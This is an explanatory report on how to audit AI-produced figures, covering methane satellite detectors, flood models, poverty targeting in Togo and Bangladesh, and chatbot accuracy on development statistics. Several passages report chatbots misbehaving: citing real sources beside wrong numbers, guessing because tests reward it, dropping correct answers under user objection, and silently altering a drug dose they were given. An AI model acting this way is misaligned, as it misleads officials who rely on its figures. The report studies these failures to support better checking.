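The data provider or the developer decides what counts as a match. The rule may require an exact copy, allow rounding to a set number of decimal places, or accept a small deviation if the text includes a word such as "about". A number that matches gets a tick, and one that doesn't gets a warning. If the model attaches no code, the number appears without a mark, and readers should treat it as unchecked.

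In Solatorio's demonstration, the record contained 5.69201612823412% and the model wrote 5.69%. The program showed a warning because the rule required an exact match. A rule that allowed rounding to two decimal places would have given 5.69% a tick, and one that allowed rounding to whole numbers would also have accepted 6%.

The display program ignores any tick that the language model writes, so the model can't mark its own numbers as verified. An ordinary citation offers less protection. The World Bank's *Strengthening governance and trust in AI-based data dissemination with Proof-Carrying Numbers* notes that models often cite a genuine source next to a wrong number. The method also checks each tagged number separately. A minister about to quote one figure would learn little about it from a test showing that a chatbot is right 95% of the time.

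The tick applies only to the number, not to the sentence around it. In the demonstration, the model wrote that growth in 2024 "is projected to be" 5.69%, although the World Bank had already published the figure for that year. If a model attached the 2024 growth record to a sentence about 2023, or about inflation, the number would still match. The method does not yet cover figures the model calculates, such as a ratio of two official numbers. Solatorio also warns that users may take the tick as a guarantee of the whole answer, and nobody has yet studied how they interpret it.

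A wrong official statistic also passes, because the program checks the answer only against the database. Solatorio writes that the method guarantees "correspondence to a chosen source, not ultimate truth". A chatbot that copied Papua New Guinea's official 2022 population estimate would have earned a tick, although the later census suggests that the estimate was too low. A better estimate from a source outside the database would not have earned one.

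### What a mathematical proof can settle

The name comes from proof-carrying code, a method from the 1990s in which a computer program arrives with a mathematical proof that it is safe to run. Such a proof is much stronger evidence than a match with a database. If an AI system claims that 8,051 is 83 × 97, anyone can check this by multiplying the two numbers, without an answer key.

A program can check longer proofs in a similar way if the AI system writes them in a formal language such as Lean. The program goes through each proof line by line and accepts it only if every line follows from the axioms or from earlier lines by a permitted rule. A proof that passes is just as valid even if the system made a thousand failed attempts first.

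The checker confirms only the statement as written, which may differ from what its author meant. Suppose a developer wants a program that sorts a list of names and writes the requirement as "the output is in alphabetical order". A machine can prove that a program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement.

Proofs have a more basic limit for population or price estimates, because axioms can't establish how many people live in a valley. A proof can show that a total follows from its parts or, as in one of Solatorio's results, that a program never marks a number as verified without a matching record. Whether the parts or the record are correct still depends on someone's observations.

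### Releasing gas on purpose

Testers can also create a case whose answer they know. Methane, a strong greenhouse gas, often leaks from oil and gas sites. Satellites can detect large plumes because the gas absorbs certain wavelengths of infrared light, but most leaks are far from any measuring instrument on the ground. Researchers at Stanford University therefore release measured amounts of gas in the Arizona desert as satellites pass overhead, and ask teams of analysts what they can see. The teams know the location but not how much gas is flowing. On some passes the researchers release nothing, to test for false alarms.

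In a trial in autumn 2022, six teams detected methane in satellite data 46 times and missed it 41 times (Sherwin, El Abbadi and colleagues, 2024, *Single-blind test of nine methane-sensing satellite systems from three continents*). They correctly reported no methane in all 34 analyses of satellite passes without a release. By the rule of three, 34 results without a false alarm are compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 9%, and the real uncertainty is larger because several teams often analysed the same pass.

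The researchers ran a much larger trial throughout 2025, with 481 controlled releases and fifteen teams from nine countries, according to Global Science's *Lo sguardo acuto dei satelliti sulle emissioni di metano*. This time false alarms were common. The supplement to *Unlocking credible space-based methane sensing through a year-long single-blind test* reports that AI-based methods wrongly found methane in 58 of 302 analyses of scenes without a release (19.2%), compared with 13 of 317 (4.1%) for other methods. The difference was statistically significant for Landsat and Sentinel-2, general-purpose satellites that record few of the wavelengths needed to identify methane. It was not significant for the other satellites, which include all the instruments built to detect methane.

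The separate counts for each team show large differences among AI methods. All 58 false alarms came from three companies: 34 from Orbio Earth, 23 from Momentick and one from Geolabe. The United Nations' International Methane Emissions Observatory also uses machine learning to find plumes, but an analyst reviews the results, and it raised no false alarms on any satellite. The results for Sentinel-2 show what that caution can cost:

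| Team | How it finds plumes | Releases detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orbio Earth | Machine learning | 38 of 50 | 23 of 42 |
| Momentick | Machine learning | 37 of 69 | 12 of 63 |
| Geolabe | Machine learning | 8 of 13 | 1 of 13 |
| ARKA | Image processing, then a person | 4 of 14 | 3 of 14 |
| Kayrros | Image processing, then a person | 12 of 69 | 0 of 62 |
| UN observatory | Machine learning, then a person | 1 of 63 | 0 of 59 |
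| Nanjing University | Image processing, partly automatic | 0 of 67 | 0 of 63 |

The Nanjing team never reported methane in Sentinel-2 scenes, so it raised no false alarms, but its results were useless for finding leaks. An auditor therefore has to plant some cases that contain what the system should find and some that don't.

Human review also complicates the comparison between AI and older methods. Růžička, Mateo-García and colleagues (2025), who describe a machine-learning system in operational use, report that the standard filters produce many false detections, which staff must remove by hand. Several teams that used such filters in Arizona inspected the images manually, which probably explains much of their low false-alarm rate.

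Even a perfect score can rest on very few cases. The non-profit Carbon Mapper, using a satellite designed to detect methane, found all 31 releases it analysed and raised no false alarms. But only five of its scenes had no gas, which is compatible with a false-alarm rate as high as 45%. A deep-learning model in *Global monitoring of methane point sources using deep learning* (2026) detected five of seven controlled releases, which is compatible with a true detection rate from 29% to 96%. The model's methane map also showed a sixth plume, but it was too faint to pass the reporting threshold.

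### From the test site to the oilfield

The share of alarms that are real depends on how common leaks are. About two thirds of the events in the 2025 trial were real releases, whereas a satellite scanning the world mostly passes over places without a large leak. Suppose one scene in 100 contains a large leak, and a detector performs as Orbio Earth's did on Sentinel-2, finding 76% of releases and raising false alarms in 55% of the other scenes. In 10,000 scenes it would find 76 leaks and raise about 5,400 false alarms. Only about one alarm in 70 would be real, compared with 38 of 61 alarms in the trial.

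The analysts also knew exactly where to look. Sherwin and colleagues caution that some plumes would have been hard to tell from background patterns without a known source, and they describe the desert site as nearly ideal for satellites. In 2025 a Dutch team noted that it sometimes saw a faint plume at the release point that it would not have reported with confidence in ordinary work. Detection rates may well be lower at real oilfields, which have tanks, flares and buildings.

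Medical laboratories have a similar problem with proficiency tests, in which an organiser sends them specimens whose contents it already knows. Technicians who recognise a test specimen may take more care than usual, and the score will then overstate the quality of their routine work. The remedy is to make planted cases look ordinary, as Qure.ai does by hiding pre-annotated calls among the others.

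To test a methane detector that reads satellite images, a tester could add artificial plumes to some real images and leave others unaltered. But Geolabe and Google both trained their detectors on images made this way. A test that used plumes from the same simulation would be nearly circular, because a detector could pass the test by learning the simulation's peculiarities and still miss real leaks.

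### Rivers withheld from training

Instead of creating a known answer, testers can hide an existing one from the model. Most rivers have no gauge to measure their flow, so flood forecasters need models that work without local measurements. In *Global prediction of extreme floods in ungauged watersheds*, Nearing and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network on weather data, land features and flow records from gauges around the world, then tested it on gauges whose records they had left out of the training.

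The model's forecasts of extreme flows up to five days ahead were about as reliable as, or more reliable than, the same-day estimates of a leading global flood system that relies on physical modelling. This is good evidence that the model learned something general about how rain becomes river flow, since it had no flow records for the rivers it was tested on. The result is only indirect evidence for rivers that nobody has measured, and how far it applies to them depends on several conditions.

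The withheld gauges must be independent of the training gauges. If one gauge is withheld but another ten kilometres upstream stays in the training data, the model has already learned from almost the same flow. Nearing and colleagues therefore also ran stricter tests that withheld whole river systems, climate zones or continents. Predicting African rivers without any African training data is a much harder test than filling gaps between European gauges.

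The measured rivers must also resemble the unmeasured ones. Suppose a model's forecasts are off by 20% on average in wet regions and by 60% in dry ones, and that 80% of the gauges are in wet regions. The average error across withheld gauges is then 28%. If 70% of the rivers without gauges are in dry regions, the average error there is 48%. An auditor can correct for this by weighting the results by climate, but weighting works only for differences she knows about and has some gauges to measure. If no gauge in the test is downstream of an unrecorded irrigation scheme, weighting can't show how badly the model does on rivers that are.

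When testers withhold a river's flow record, the model still has the other data about the place. In Germany, that includes dense rainfall measurements, but a river without gauges in a poor country may have hardly any weather stations nearby. The model then has to work from worse rainfall estimates than it had in the test. Testers could imitate this by replacing the German rainfall data with the coarser satellite estimates available everywhere, then measure how much worse the forecasts get.

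Repeated testing on the same withheld gauges also weakens the result. If developers try fifty versions of a model and keep the one with the best score, part of its lead will be luck. They can avoid this by reserving a final set of gauges that nobody consults until the model is finished. Temporary gauges on a few randomly chosen rivers would provide even stronger evidence, because they would show how the model performs where people intend to use it.

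## Poverty estimates and aid decisions

*Geographic microtargeting of social assistance with high-resolution poverty maps* notes that central governments often lack recent and reliable data on each family's living conditions, so they cannot simply send money to everyone below a poverty line. Some governments and charities now use machine learning to estimate wealth from satellite images or mobile phone records, and pay the people with the lowest estimates. A poor family whose estimate is too high gets nothing, and usually nobody checks for such errors afterward.

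### From a small survey to a wealth estimate

Both methods start with a survey, in which interviewers ask a few thousand households about their possessions, floors and roofs. Statisticians combine the answers into a wealth index. A model learns to predict that index from the surveyed households' images or phone records, then estimates it for everyone else.

In *A satellite foundation model for improved wealth monitoring* (2026), Zheng, Higuera-Mendieta and colleagues first trained a neural network on three million pairs of satellite images, without any wealth data. Each pair showed the same settlement in two seasons, so that the network would learn to ignore changes such as crops turning green. They then trained it on Demographic and Health Surveys and mapped wealth across Africa in cells six kilometres wide. In surveyed places excluded from training, the model accounted for 63% of the variation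 in wealth.

A map like this gives one average for everyone in a map cell, so it cannot distinguish a shopkeeper from the landless family next door. Phone records describe individuals, which makes that distinction possible. For each call, operators typically log both numbers, the time, the duration and the cell tower, according to *Expanding Perspectives on Data Privacy* (2024), a study of attitudes in rural Togo. Researchers turn these logs into hundreds of statistics per subscriber, such as how many people she calls and how far she travels. They then survey some subscribers and train a model to predict living standards from the statistics.

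Experts disagree about how long such models stay accurate without new surveys. When the United States announced the end of the Demographic and Health Surveys, BenYishay (2025), in *Can AI help beat poverty?*, expected satellite models to fill the gap for a year or two and then deteriorate rapidly. Zheng and colleagues got more hopeful results in Malawi and Mozambique, where a model trained on one census still had substantial predictive power when they applied it to images from ten years later. The old census figures were much less accurate as estimates of later wealth. In Mozambique, using each place's 2007 wealth as the estimate for 2017 would have been less accurate than giving every place the 2017 average.

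Those tests used full censuses, and accuracy fell when the researchers trained the model on a sparse survey instead. The tests also measured only possessions and housing, while official poverty statistics usually rely on income or consumption. A family's income or consumption can collapse in a month while its possessions and housing stay the same.

### The pull towards the average

Wealth models tend to overestimate the wealth of poor places and underestimate that of rich ones. Suppose a wealth index has an average of 0, and a programme pays every household below −1.5. If a model's estimates are only 60% as far from the average as the true scores, a household with a true score of −2 will get an estimate of −1.2 and receive nothing. Only households with true scores below −2.5 will qualify.

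The compression occurs because developers train the models to minimise the average size of their errors. When an image is ambiguous, the safest prediction is close to the values most common in the training data. *Debiasing Machine Learning Predictions for Causal Inference Without Additional Ground Truth Data* (Pettersson, Jerzak and Daoud, 2025) gives the example of a village that looks like an 80 on a scale of 0 to 100. If that value appears only once in the training data but values around 70 appear thousands of times, the model will predict something closer to 70.

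Models trained on satellite images and surveys from 30 African countries accounted for about 75% of the variation in wealth, but their predictions differed by only 0.79 points on average for every one-point difference in measured wealth. Studies that use such predictions to test whether aid works can therefore understate its effect. If a project raised a district's wealth index by 10 points, a map based on these predictions would show a rise of about 8.

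Analysts can reverse much of this without new interviews. They hold back part of an existing survey, measure how much the model compresses wealth there, and stretch all its predictions by the same factor. In the example above, they would divide −1.2 by 0.6 to get −2. Pettersson and colleagues tested this on simulated aid projects with known effects. For each unit of true effect, the estimated effects rose by 0.54 before the correction and by 1.01 after it.

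They also propose a more elaborate correction, which adjusts each prediction according to how common similar predictions are, and report that it cut the average error in district wealth from 2.67 points to 2.39. That result needs checking because, by the formula as printed and with the settings they describe, the adjustments should cancel out across any group for which analysts calculate them, leaving the group's average unchanged.

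Stretching has drawbacks for decisions about individual households. It magnifies random errors too, so if a household is truly at −1 but its prediction is −0.95, the prediction moves to −1.58 and the household gets money meant for someone poorer. Stretching also assumes that the compression is the same everywhere. If the model keeps 60% of the distance in surveyed districts but only 40% in an unsurveyed one, the prediction for a household at −2 in the unsurveyed district will move from −0.8 to −1.33, and the household will still not receive aid. And if a programme pays the poorest 29% instead of everyone below a fixed line, stretching all the predictions equally doesn't change who gets paid, because their order stays the same.

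### Towns and countryside

Satellite images show clearly whether a place is a town or a village, and towns are usually richer. A model can therefore score well nationally even if it is bad at identifying the poorest villages. *Fairness and representation in satellite-based poverty maps* (Aiken, Rolf and Blumenstock, 2023) tested this in ten countries by simulating programmes that use the maps to pay the poorest fifth of areas. When the whole country was eligible, the programmes reached 54% to 71% of the areas that should have received aid, depending on the country. The range was 46% to 65% for programmes limited to towns, and 38% to 73% for those limited to the countryside.

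The national programmes also misallocated aid between urban and rural areas. In eight countries, including India, Kenya and Nigeria, rural areas got 1 to 5 percentage points less than they would have under the survey figures, mainly because the maps' estimates were pulled towards the average, which made rural areas look richer. In the Philippines and the United States, rural areas got 2 to 3 points more. Wealth and urbanisation are less closely linked in those two countries, and the maps seem to have missed poor city districts because those districts are built up.

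Shifting the predictions so that the urban and rural averages matched the survey often improved the division of aid. But it can make the division worse where the main problem is missing the urban poor, and in Mexico it created a new bias towards rural areas. The correction also required a reliable record of which areas are urban. It achieved little in most countries when that record was inferred from the satellite images.

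BenYishay reports that wealth models in Ghana performed better for male-headed households than for female-headed ones, partly because the training surveys included fewer female-headed households. An auditor who tests the models on the same surveys will also have fewer female-headed households with which to detect the error.

### Togo's Novissi programme

Togo used satellite and phone estimates in Novissi, an emergency cash programme that began in April 2020, after COVID-19 lockdowns had stopped many people from working. The government had no registry of poor households, and its last census, from 2011, did not record wealth. It first paid about 510,000 people in and around the capital, Lomé, whose voter registration listed an informal occupation such as hairdresser or taxi driver. It then wanted to reach the poorest people in the 100 poorest of the country's 397 cantons, its smallest administrative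 areas, but had enough money for only 29% of those who registered there.

Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022), in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*, describe the system they helped Togo's government build. The system ranked the cantons using a satellite wealth map trained on surveys from neighbouring countries. To rank individuals, the researchers obtained records from both of Togo's mobile operators and calculated between 857 and 1,042 statistics for each subscriber. In September 2020 the national statistics institute interviewed 8,915 subscribers by phone. The researchers trained a model on their answers and used it to score everyone on the network.

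The researchers used the same phone survey to train and test the model, repeatedly training it on most of the respondents and testing it on the rest. Only 35% of the phone numbers they drew led to a completed interview, and they reweighted the answers to account for this.

The phone interviews were too short to measure consumption, so the reference measure of poverty was itself an estimate. It came from a proxy means test, a formula that predicts consumption from a few facts such as household size and possessions. In an earlier survey, this formula accounted for 48% of the variation in consumption. One of its inputs was the prefecture, an area made up of cantons. Including it favored any method that selects people by prefecture, and probably also the phone model, which relied heavily on where people made their calls.

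The researchers therefore ran a second test, which simulated a national programme. It used a survey from 2018 and 2019 in which interviewers visited homes and recorded spending on more than 200 items, a much better measure of poverty. However, the test included only the 4,171 of 6,171 households that the researchers could match to phone records, and households that gave no phone number consumed about a third less per person than those that did.

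| Way of choosing recipients | Share of the poorest 29% missed, rural programme | Share missed, simulated national programme |
|---|---|---|
| Phone records and machine learning | 53% | 50% |
| Everyone in the poorest prefectures | 61% | 55% |
| Everyone in the poorest cantons | 67% | 52% |
| Farm workers first | 59% | 48% |
| Informal workers first, as in Lomé | 78% | 76% |
| Index of household possessions | 70% | 46% |
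| Proxy means test for every household | Not tested | 37% |
| Choosing at random | 70% | 71% |

### Better or worse than what?

Aiken and colleagues report that the phone model reduced exclusion errors by 4% to 21% in relative terms compared with geographic targeting. The largest reduction was from 67% with canton targeting to 53% with the phone model in the rural programme, and the smallest was from 52% to 50% in the national simulation. Compared with methods that need a full social registry, which lists every household and its living conditions, the phone model increased exclusion errors by 9% to 35%.

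Both results are correct, so an auditor cannot say whether a system "reduces exclusion errors" without naming the alternative. The sensible comparison is with whatever the agency would otherwise do. Togo had no registry in 2020 and no time to build one, so the relevant alternative was geographic targeting. The registry result matters more for a government planning a permanent programme, which may have time to register every household. A company selling such a system could make it look even better by comparing it with the informal-worker rule from Lomé, since exclusion errors in the rural programme were about a third lower with the system than under that rule.

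The registry result is also a best case, because the researchers developed and tested the proxy means test on the same survey, whereas a government would often apply a formula that is several years old. The phone model also loses accuracy with age. When the researchers used a model and phone records from roughly 18 months earlier, the share of the poor it identified fell by 5 to 7 percentage points, nearly as much as its advantage over geographic targeting. Accuracy also varied between regions of Togo, according to *Can Strategic Data Collection Improve the Performance of Poverty Prediction Models?* (2022).

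### People who never reached the model

The 53% error rate includes only the model's mistakes among people who already used a phone. To get money, a person also needed a voter card, a SIM card and enough literacy to complete a registration menu. About 40% of voters in the eligible cantons tried to register, and 72% of those who tried eventually succeeded, after four attempts on average. Among poor people who registered, the model identified 61%. If poor voters registered at the same rate as others, the programme reached fewer than one in five of the poorest.

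An audit of the model alone can also miss unfairness in the programme. The researchers found that the model did not wrongly exclude women more often than men. But in the 2018–2019 survey, only 33% of rural women owned a phone, compared with 71% of rural men. Some women could register a SIM card on a relative's phone, but the fairness check left out those who could not.

### A direct comparison in Bangladesh

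A later study, *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection* (Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues, 2025), compared phone-based targeting with household visits and community meetings. The researchers worked with the charity GiveDirectly, which paid about $300 each to 22,000 households in southern Bangladesh. They measured the consumption of 5,006 households and checked how well each method identified the poorest 21%. A proxy means test based on household visits found 52% of them, the phone model 32% and community meetings 26%, compared with the 21% that random selection would have found.

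The yardstick may have somewhat favored the proxy means test, as happened with prefecture targeting in Togo. The test uses household size, and the researchers also divided by household size to calculate the yardstick, consumption per person. If an interviewer counted too many people in a home, both measures would make the family look poorer. This probably explains little of a gap as wide as 20 percentage points, though.

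Phone data did much better in Afghanistan. *Program Targeting with Machine Learning and Mobile Phone Data* (2022) found it nearly as accurate as measures of possessions or consumption at identifying very poor households that owned phones. The study judged each method by how well it reproduced the selections of an existing anti-poverty programme. *Poverty Mapping* (2026), a review of the field, repeats the Afghan study's warning that such systems may miss the most marginalised people where few own phones. In the Bangladesh study, only 4% of households had no phone, and those households were no poorer than the rest.

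The argument for using phone data in Bangladesh was that it cost less than visiting households. If an agency with $10 million has to screen a million households at $5 a visit, it spends half its budget before anyone receives aid. In simulations for both Bangladesh and Togo, phone-based targeting did the most good when the budget was small relative to the number of households to screen. Aiken and colleagues estimate that this could be true of up to 30% of countries' social assistance programmes.

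### Objections to automated targeting

Phone records show whom people call and roughly where they are. The Novissi researchers replaced each phone number with a code but acknowledge that someone could still identify some people in such data. They obtained consent from the people they surveyed, but the model scored every subscriber. In Bangladesh, the operators' staff calculated the phone statistics, and only for households that had agreed. A national programme could ask for consent when people register.

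A refused applicant also cannot see which of a thousand statistics counted against her. The researchers in Togo tested a rule that anyone could understand, which was to pay those who spent least on calls and texts. It missed 68% of the poorest in the rural programme, while the model missed 53%, and people could have learned to cheat the rule by making fewer calls. Aiken, Rolf and Blumenstock also warn that officials may mistake the output of poverty maps for an objective measurement.

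Defenders reply that older methods make serious errors too. The Bangladesh study cites a 2004 review in which a quarter of programmes aimed at the poor in low-income countries gave more to richer households. The Novissi researchers recommend phone data as a supplement in emergencies and where records are outdated, not as a replacement for household visits or community selection.

Some critics would avoid selection and pay everyone a smaller amount. Novissi's rural budget of about $4 million would have given each registrant roughly $26. In the researchers' simulations, every targeting method could do more good than equal payments if it paid the right number of people. That result depends on how much weight they gave to poverty. Under their formula, an extra dollar is worth eight times as much to someone who lives on half the money.

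### Why wrongly refused people stay hidden

Neighbours may complain when a wealthy shopkeeper gets money, but a person who was wrongly refused leaves at most a rejected application, and a person who never applied leaves no record. The agency has little incentive to look for either, because it may have to pay each one it finds.

Auditors who visit only the recipients of an aid programme cannot tell how many poor applicants it has missed, however many recipients they visit. Suppose 10,000 people register for a programme that pays everyone whom a model places below the poverty line. The model places 2,900 people there, and auditors who visit a random sample of them find that 80% are poor, or about 2,320 people. If 10% of the 7,100 refused applicants are also poor, the programme has missed 710 poor people, or 23% of all the poor who registered. If 60% of them are poor, it has missed 4,260, or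 65%.

When the number of payments is fixed, as in Novissi, every payment to a better-off person takes the place of one to a poor person. By visiting recipients, auditors can find out how many payments went to better-off people who registered, but not which poor people missed out or how poor they are.

### Surveying the people who were refused

The most direct remedy is to interview a random sample of refused applicants. If auditors visit 300 of the 7,100 and find 105 poor households, they can estimate that the programme wrongly refused about 2,500 people, or roughly half of the poor who registered. They should measure consumption or income directly, because if they relied on the proxy means test used to train the model, they would miss any error the test and the model share.

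If the interviews take place after the payments, recipients will look richer than they were when the model scored them, and the programme will seem to have chosen badly. Auditors can avoid this by interviewing both groups before any money arrives. They should also tell families that their answers will not affect anyone's payment, or some will hide possessions.

A list of refused applicants omits people who did not complete an application. In Togo, the programme's records include about 69,000 phone numbers from which registration was started but never completed, and auditors could sample these as well. Finding people who had no phone, or had never heard of the programme, requires a household survey in the eligible area.

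### Appeals and community review

Appeals also reveal errors with little work by the auditor, but they cannot show how common errors are. Suppose 200 of the 7,100 refused applicants appeal and officials uphold 120 of the appeals. If the officials were right, the programme made at least 120 mistakes. The 60% success rate cannot be applied to the 6,900 who did not appeal, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. A small number of appeals is not evidence of accuracy either, because someone who needed four attempts to register may not manage an appeal, and many people will not know that they can appeal.

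Appeals are more useful for finding out why a model fails. If many come from people who had recently bought a new SIM card, auditors can check how the model treats subscribers with little history, then sample more of them to measure the model's error rate for that group. In Novissi, 27% of registrations did not match any earlier phone activity. Officials need new evidence, such as a home visit, to decide an appeal, because running the same phone records through the same model will give the same answer.

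Neighbours may know about an illness or a lost job that no phone record shows. But when 12 to 25 residents ranked the households in their neighbourhood at the community meetings in Bangladesh, they were only slightly better than chance at finding the households that consumed least. The meetings were more likely than the phone model to choose widows and widowers. Residents may have been using private knowledge, or they may have thought that widows deserved help however much they consumed. A disagreement between the meeting and the model is therefore a reason to visit the household, but it doesn't prove that the model was wrong.

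Cider is an open-source program for targeting aid with phone data. Global Policy Lab's *Recommendations* for its users advises agencies to compare the phone model with every other method they could feasibly use. These include geographic targeting at several levels, random selection and, if the survey measured income or consumption, a proxy means test and an index of possessions. Following this advice makes it harder for an agency to publish only a flattering comparison. The guidance also advises agencies to check whether the model overestimates or underestimates the poverty of particular groups, and to interview potential beneficiaries and others to decide which groups to examine.

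Global Policy Lab also recommends an external audit, because an agency that reviews its own programme has a conflict of interest. Researchers who help to build a system have one too, even when they publish unfavourable results, as the Novissi team did. But outsiders cannot easily repeat the Novissi tests, because the phone records are confidential. The researchers can only tell other academics how to request the records from the operators and the government.

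## Chatbot answers on thinly documented subjects

An official who needs a country's birth rate or poverty rate can ask a chatbot instead of using a survey or satellite map. The chatbot's language model learned from text, and there is little text for many poor countries, small languages and local matters. The same shortage makes searching the web for a second source a weaker check on the answer.

### Why rare facts come out wrong

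A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. Thousands of documents give the population of France, so after "The population of France is" the right figure is far more probable than any other. If a single report gives the fertility rate of a Nigerian state, the model may have learned only that a number between 3 and 7 belongs there, and it will write a number in that range. Both sentences are equally fluent, because the model learned their wording from many similar sentences about other places.

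*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) relates a model's errors to how rarely facts appear in its training text, for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, a model that has had only its initial training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no mistakes. Fertility rates are easier to guess than birthdays because neighbouring states resemble one another, but a plausible guess can still be wrong enough to mislead a health ministry.

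They also argue that common tests encourage guessing. Most give no marks for "I don't know" and deduct none for a wrong answer, so a model with a one-in-ten chance of being right scores better if it guesses. Developers who train models to do well on such tests end up with models that guess.

### Country statistics

*WorldBench* (Moayeri, Tabassi and Feizi, 2024) asked 20 models released in 2023 for 11 World Bank statistics, such as unemployment and maternal mortality, in about 200 countries. It measured error as the gap between the model's figure and the World Bank's, divided by the larger of the two, so an answer that is half or double the official figure has an error of 0.5. The average error was 0.32 for North America and 0.46 for sub-Saharan Africa. The 15 countries with the lowest errors were all high-income, and the 15 with the highest were all low-income.

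Some of this gap may arise because some questions are easier to answer for rich countries. Nearly everyone in a rich country has electricity, so a model can answer "100%" without having learned anything about the place, whereas the share in a poor country might be 10% or 70%. The World Bank's figures are also likely to be less reliable where surveys are rare, and the test counts any difference from them as the model's error.

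Some models cited a source without being asked. In 650 answers that mentioned the World Bank, the average error was 0.47, and answers with citations were no more accurate than those without.

Newer models still have a wide gap. Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues (2026), in *NaijaFacts*, worked with native speakers of four Nigerian languages to write 100 questions, mostly about population and health statistics. They put the same questions to eight models about Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States, in English and in each Nigerian language. The average share of correct answers was highest in English and lowest in Yorùbá:

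| Country asked about | Asked in English | Asked in Yorùbá |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 50% | 27% |
| United Kingdom | 49% | 28% |
| Nigeria | 20% | 11% |

The three strongest models, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6, got 66% to 79% right on the two rich countries but only 28% or 29% on Nigeria when asked in English. The grading allowed for little more than rounding, so a figure 5% too high counted as wrong. Someone who needs only a rough figure might find the models more useful than these scores suggest.

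The Nigerian score also depends heavily on the report of the country's 2024 Demographic and Health Survey, which was published in 2025 and supplied 81 of the 100 answers. A model whose training text predates that report could not have learned the figures. Afolabi and colleagues reject this explanation because the models did no better on questions from the 2006 census, but there were only three of those.

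Afolabi and colleagues' larger test is stronger evidence. They put 6,689 questions in English about all 54 African countries to Claude Opus 5, which answered 96% correctly on culture, 98% on politics and 26% on statistics. A ministry that tried out a chatbot by asking about capitals and presidents would greatly overestimate its accuracy on infant mortality. The researchers suspect that scores on statistics are low because statistical offices publish their figures in tables inside PDF reports, while models learn mostly from running prose.

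The amount of text about a country cannot fully explain how well the models did. There is far more online text about the United States than about the United Kingdom, yet the models did equally well on both. Perhaps extra text helps little once a country is well covered.

Rich countries have thinly documented facts too. Afolabi and colleagues cite a test on American counties in which the best results were 57% on narrative questions and under 16% on numerical ones. In a British trial, market researchers asked several chatbots about the country's gross domestic product in 1973, assuming that only a few specialist websites would have the answer. Most got it wrong or refused, according to Research Live's *Generative AI models mostly inaccurate when sourcing statistical data, finds trial*. One was right the first time and another on the second attempt.

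Studies of opinions and customs also find larger errors for poorer countries, though the link is weaker. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026) found that income per person accounted for 11% to 27% of the variation in error between countries, depending on the model. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026), four models were more accurate about everyday norms in more developed societies. But those societies also tended to have less unusual norms, and people there drew sharper distinctions between situations. Controlling for these two features removed most of the apparent effect of development, and in some analyses all of it.

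### The UNICEF test

UNICEF asked six models questions about global development statistics and reported an average accuracy of 21.2%, the most widely quoted figure on this subject. Clubic's *L’ONU s’allie à Google pour préparer ses données mondiales* lists the models as GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash. None was among the strongest models available when UNICEF announced the result in September 2026. News reports differ on whether the total of more than 133,000 in UNICEF's test counts questions or answers.

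About three in five answers contained no usable number, usually because the model hedged, so the meaning of the 21.2% depends on how UNICEF scored those answers. If UNICEF counted them as wrong, just over half of the answers with a number were correct. If it excluded them, fewer than one in ten questions got a correct answer. Both conventions are in use. For example, Gapminder's *Artificial Worldview Benchmark Methodology* excludes indecisive answers from its percentage.

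The test is described in an internal working paper that has not yet been peer reviewed. UNICEF plans to release the method, code and data when a journal publishes the paper. Until then, outsiders cannot tell how close a number had to be to count as correct, or whether the models could search the web, which would have made the task much easier than recalling figures from training.

The hedging also shows that chatbots don't always sound sure of themselves. An official loses some time to a hedged answer, but an invented number is worse because it may end up in a budget.

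UNICEF repeated the questions two days later. When a model gave a number both times, the two matched in only about half of cases. Asking twice is a quick way to spot an unreliable figure, but it works better on some subjects than others. Moayeri and colleagues found that the spread of a model's repeated answers correlated strongly with its error on population (0.75) but only weakly on maternal mortality (0.16).

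### Asking in another language

UNESCO and University College London tested up to 33 models in 13 languages on climate science. Average accuracy was 88.6% in English, 83.6% in Hindi and Bengali, 81.4% in Urdu and 78.3% in Swahili, according to allAfrica's *AI Gets Climate Science Right* (2026). The models were therefore wrong nearly twice as often in Swahili as in English. Climate science is well documented, so these figures mainly measure how much accuracy drops in less common languages. They do not show how accurate the models are on thinly documented subjects such as Tanzanian crop prices.

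For questions about Nigerian statistics, changing the language of the question or answer helps only a little. When Afolabi and colleagues asked questions in Nigerian languages but requested answers in English, average accuracy changed by less than two percentage points for each language tested. Asking in English instead of Yorùbá raised accuracy by nine points, but four out of five answers were still wrong.

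Challenging the answer is not a reliable check either. UNESCO's researchers disputed correct answers from 15 models, first with simple disagreement and later with claimed expertise and fabricated evidence. Every model changed some of its answers, and about eight in ten of those changes came at the first objection. A figure may therefore be correct even if a chatbot withdraws it when a user doubts it.

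### The UN's data platform

On 17 September 2026 the United Nations launched the UN System Data Commons, a website built with Google's open-source software. People can search nearly 44 million data points in ordinary language and trace them to their source, according to UNECA's *New UN system platform puts millions of data points at users’ fingertips* (2026). AI systems can query the site through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting them to outside databases, so a chatbot can look up a figure instead of relying on its training data. Mint's *UN partners with Google to launch AI-ready data platform* reports that 26 UN bodies have pledged support and nearly 20 had supplied data at launch. The UN aims to include 80% of its statistical datasets by 2027.

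The platform addresses chatbots' trouble reading statistical databases. Because of this trouble, the World Bank explains, chatbots often take official figures from news stories and other secondary sources, which may be wrong or out of date. Some evidence also suggests that looking figures up improves answers about poor countries most. In *WorldBench*, a model from the company Cohere had an average error of 0.42 from memory and 0.23 with web search, and the gap between the best and worst income groups shrank from 0.15 to 0.02. However, that was one model, and it searched the open web rather than an official database.

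In a study of questions about public education and workforce data, pointing models to the right sources and tools did not improve the results, Giving Compass reports, and models sometimes answered a different question from the one asked. A model can also change a figure it has just read. Solatorio cites an experiment in which a model given a text with an altered drug dose sometimes "corrected" the dose to another value. Proof-Carrying Numbers, his method for matching a chatbot's figures to a database, would catch a miscopied number but not a misread question. The platform's developers advise users to check the original datasets before publishing anything important, according to AzerNEWS's *UN and Google launch global AI data platform*.

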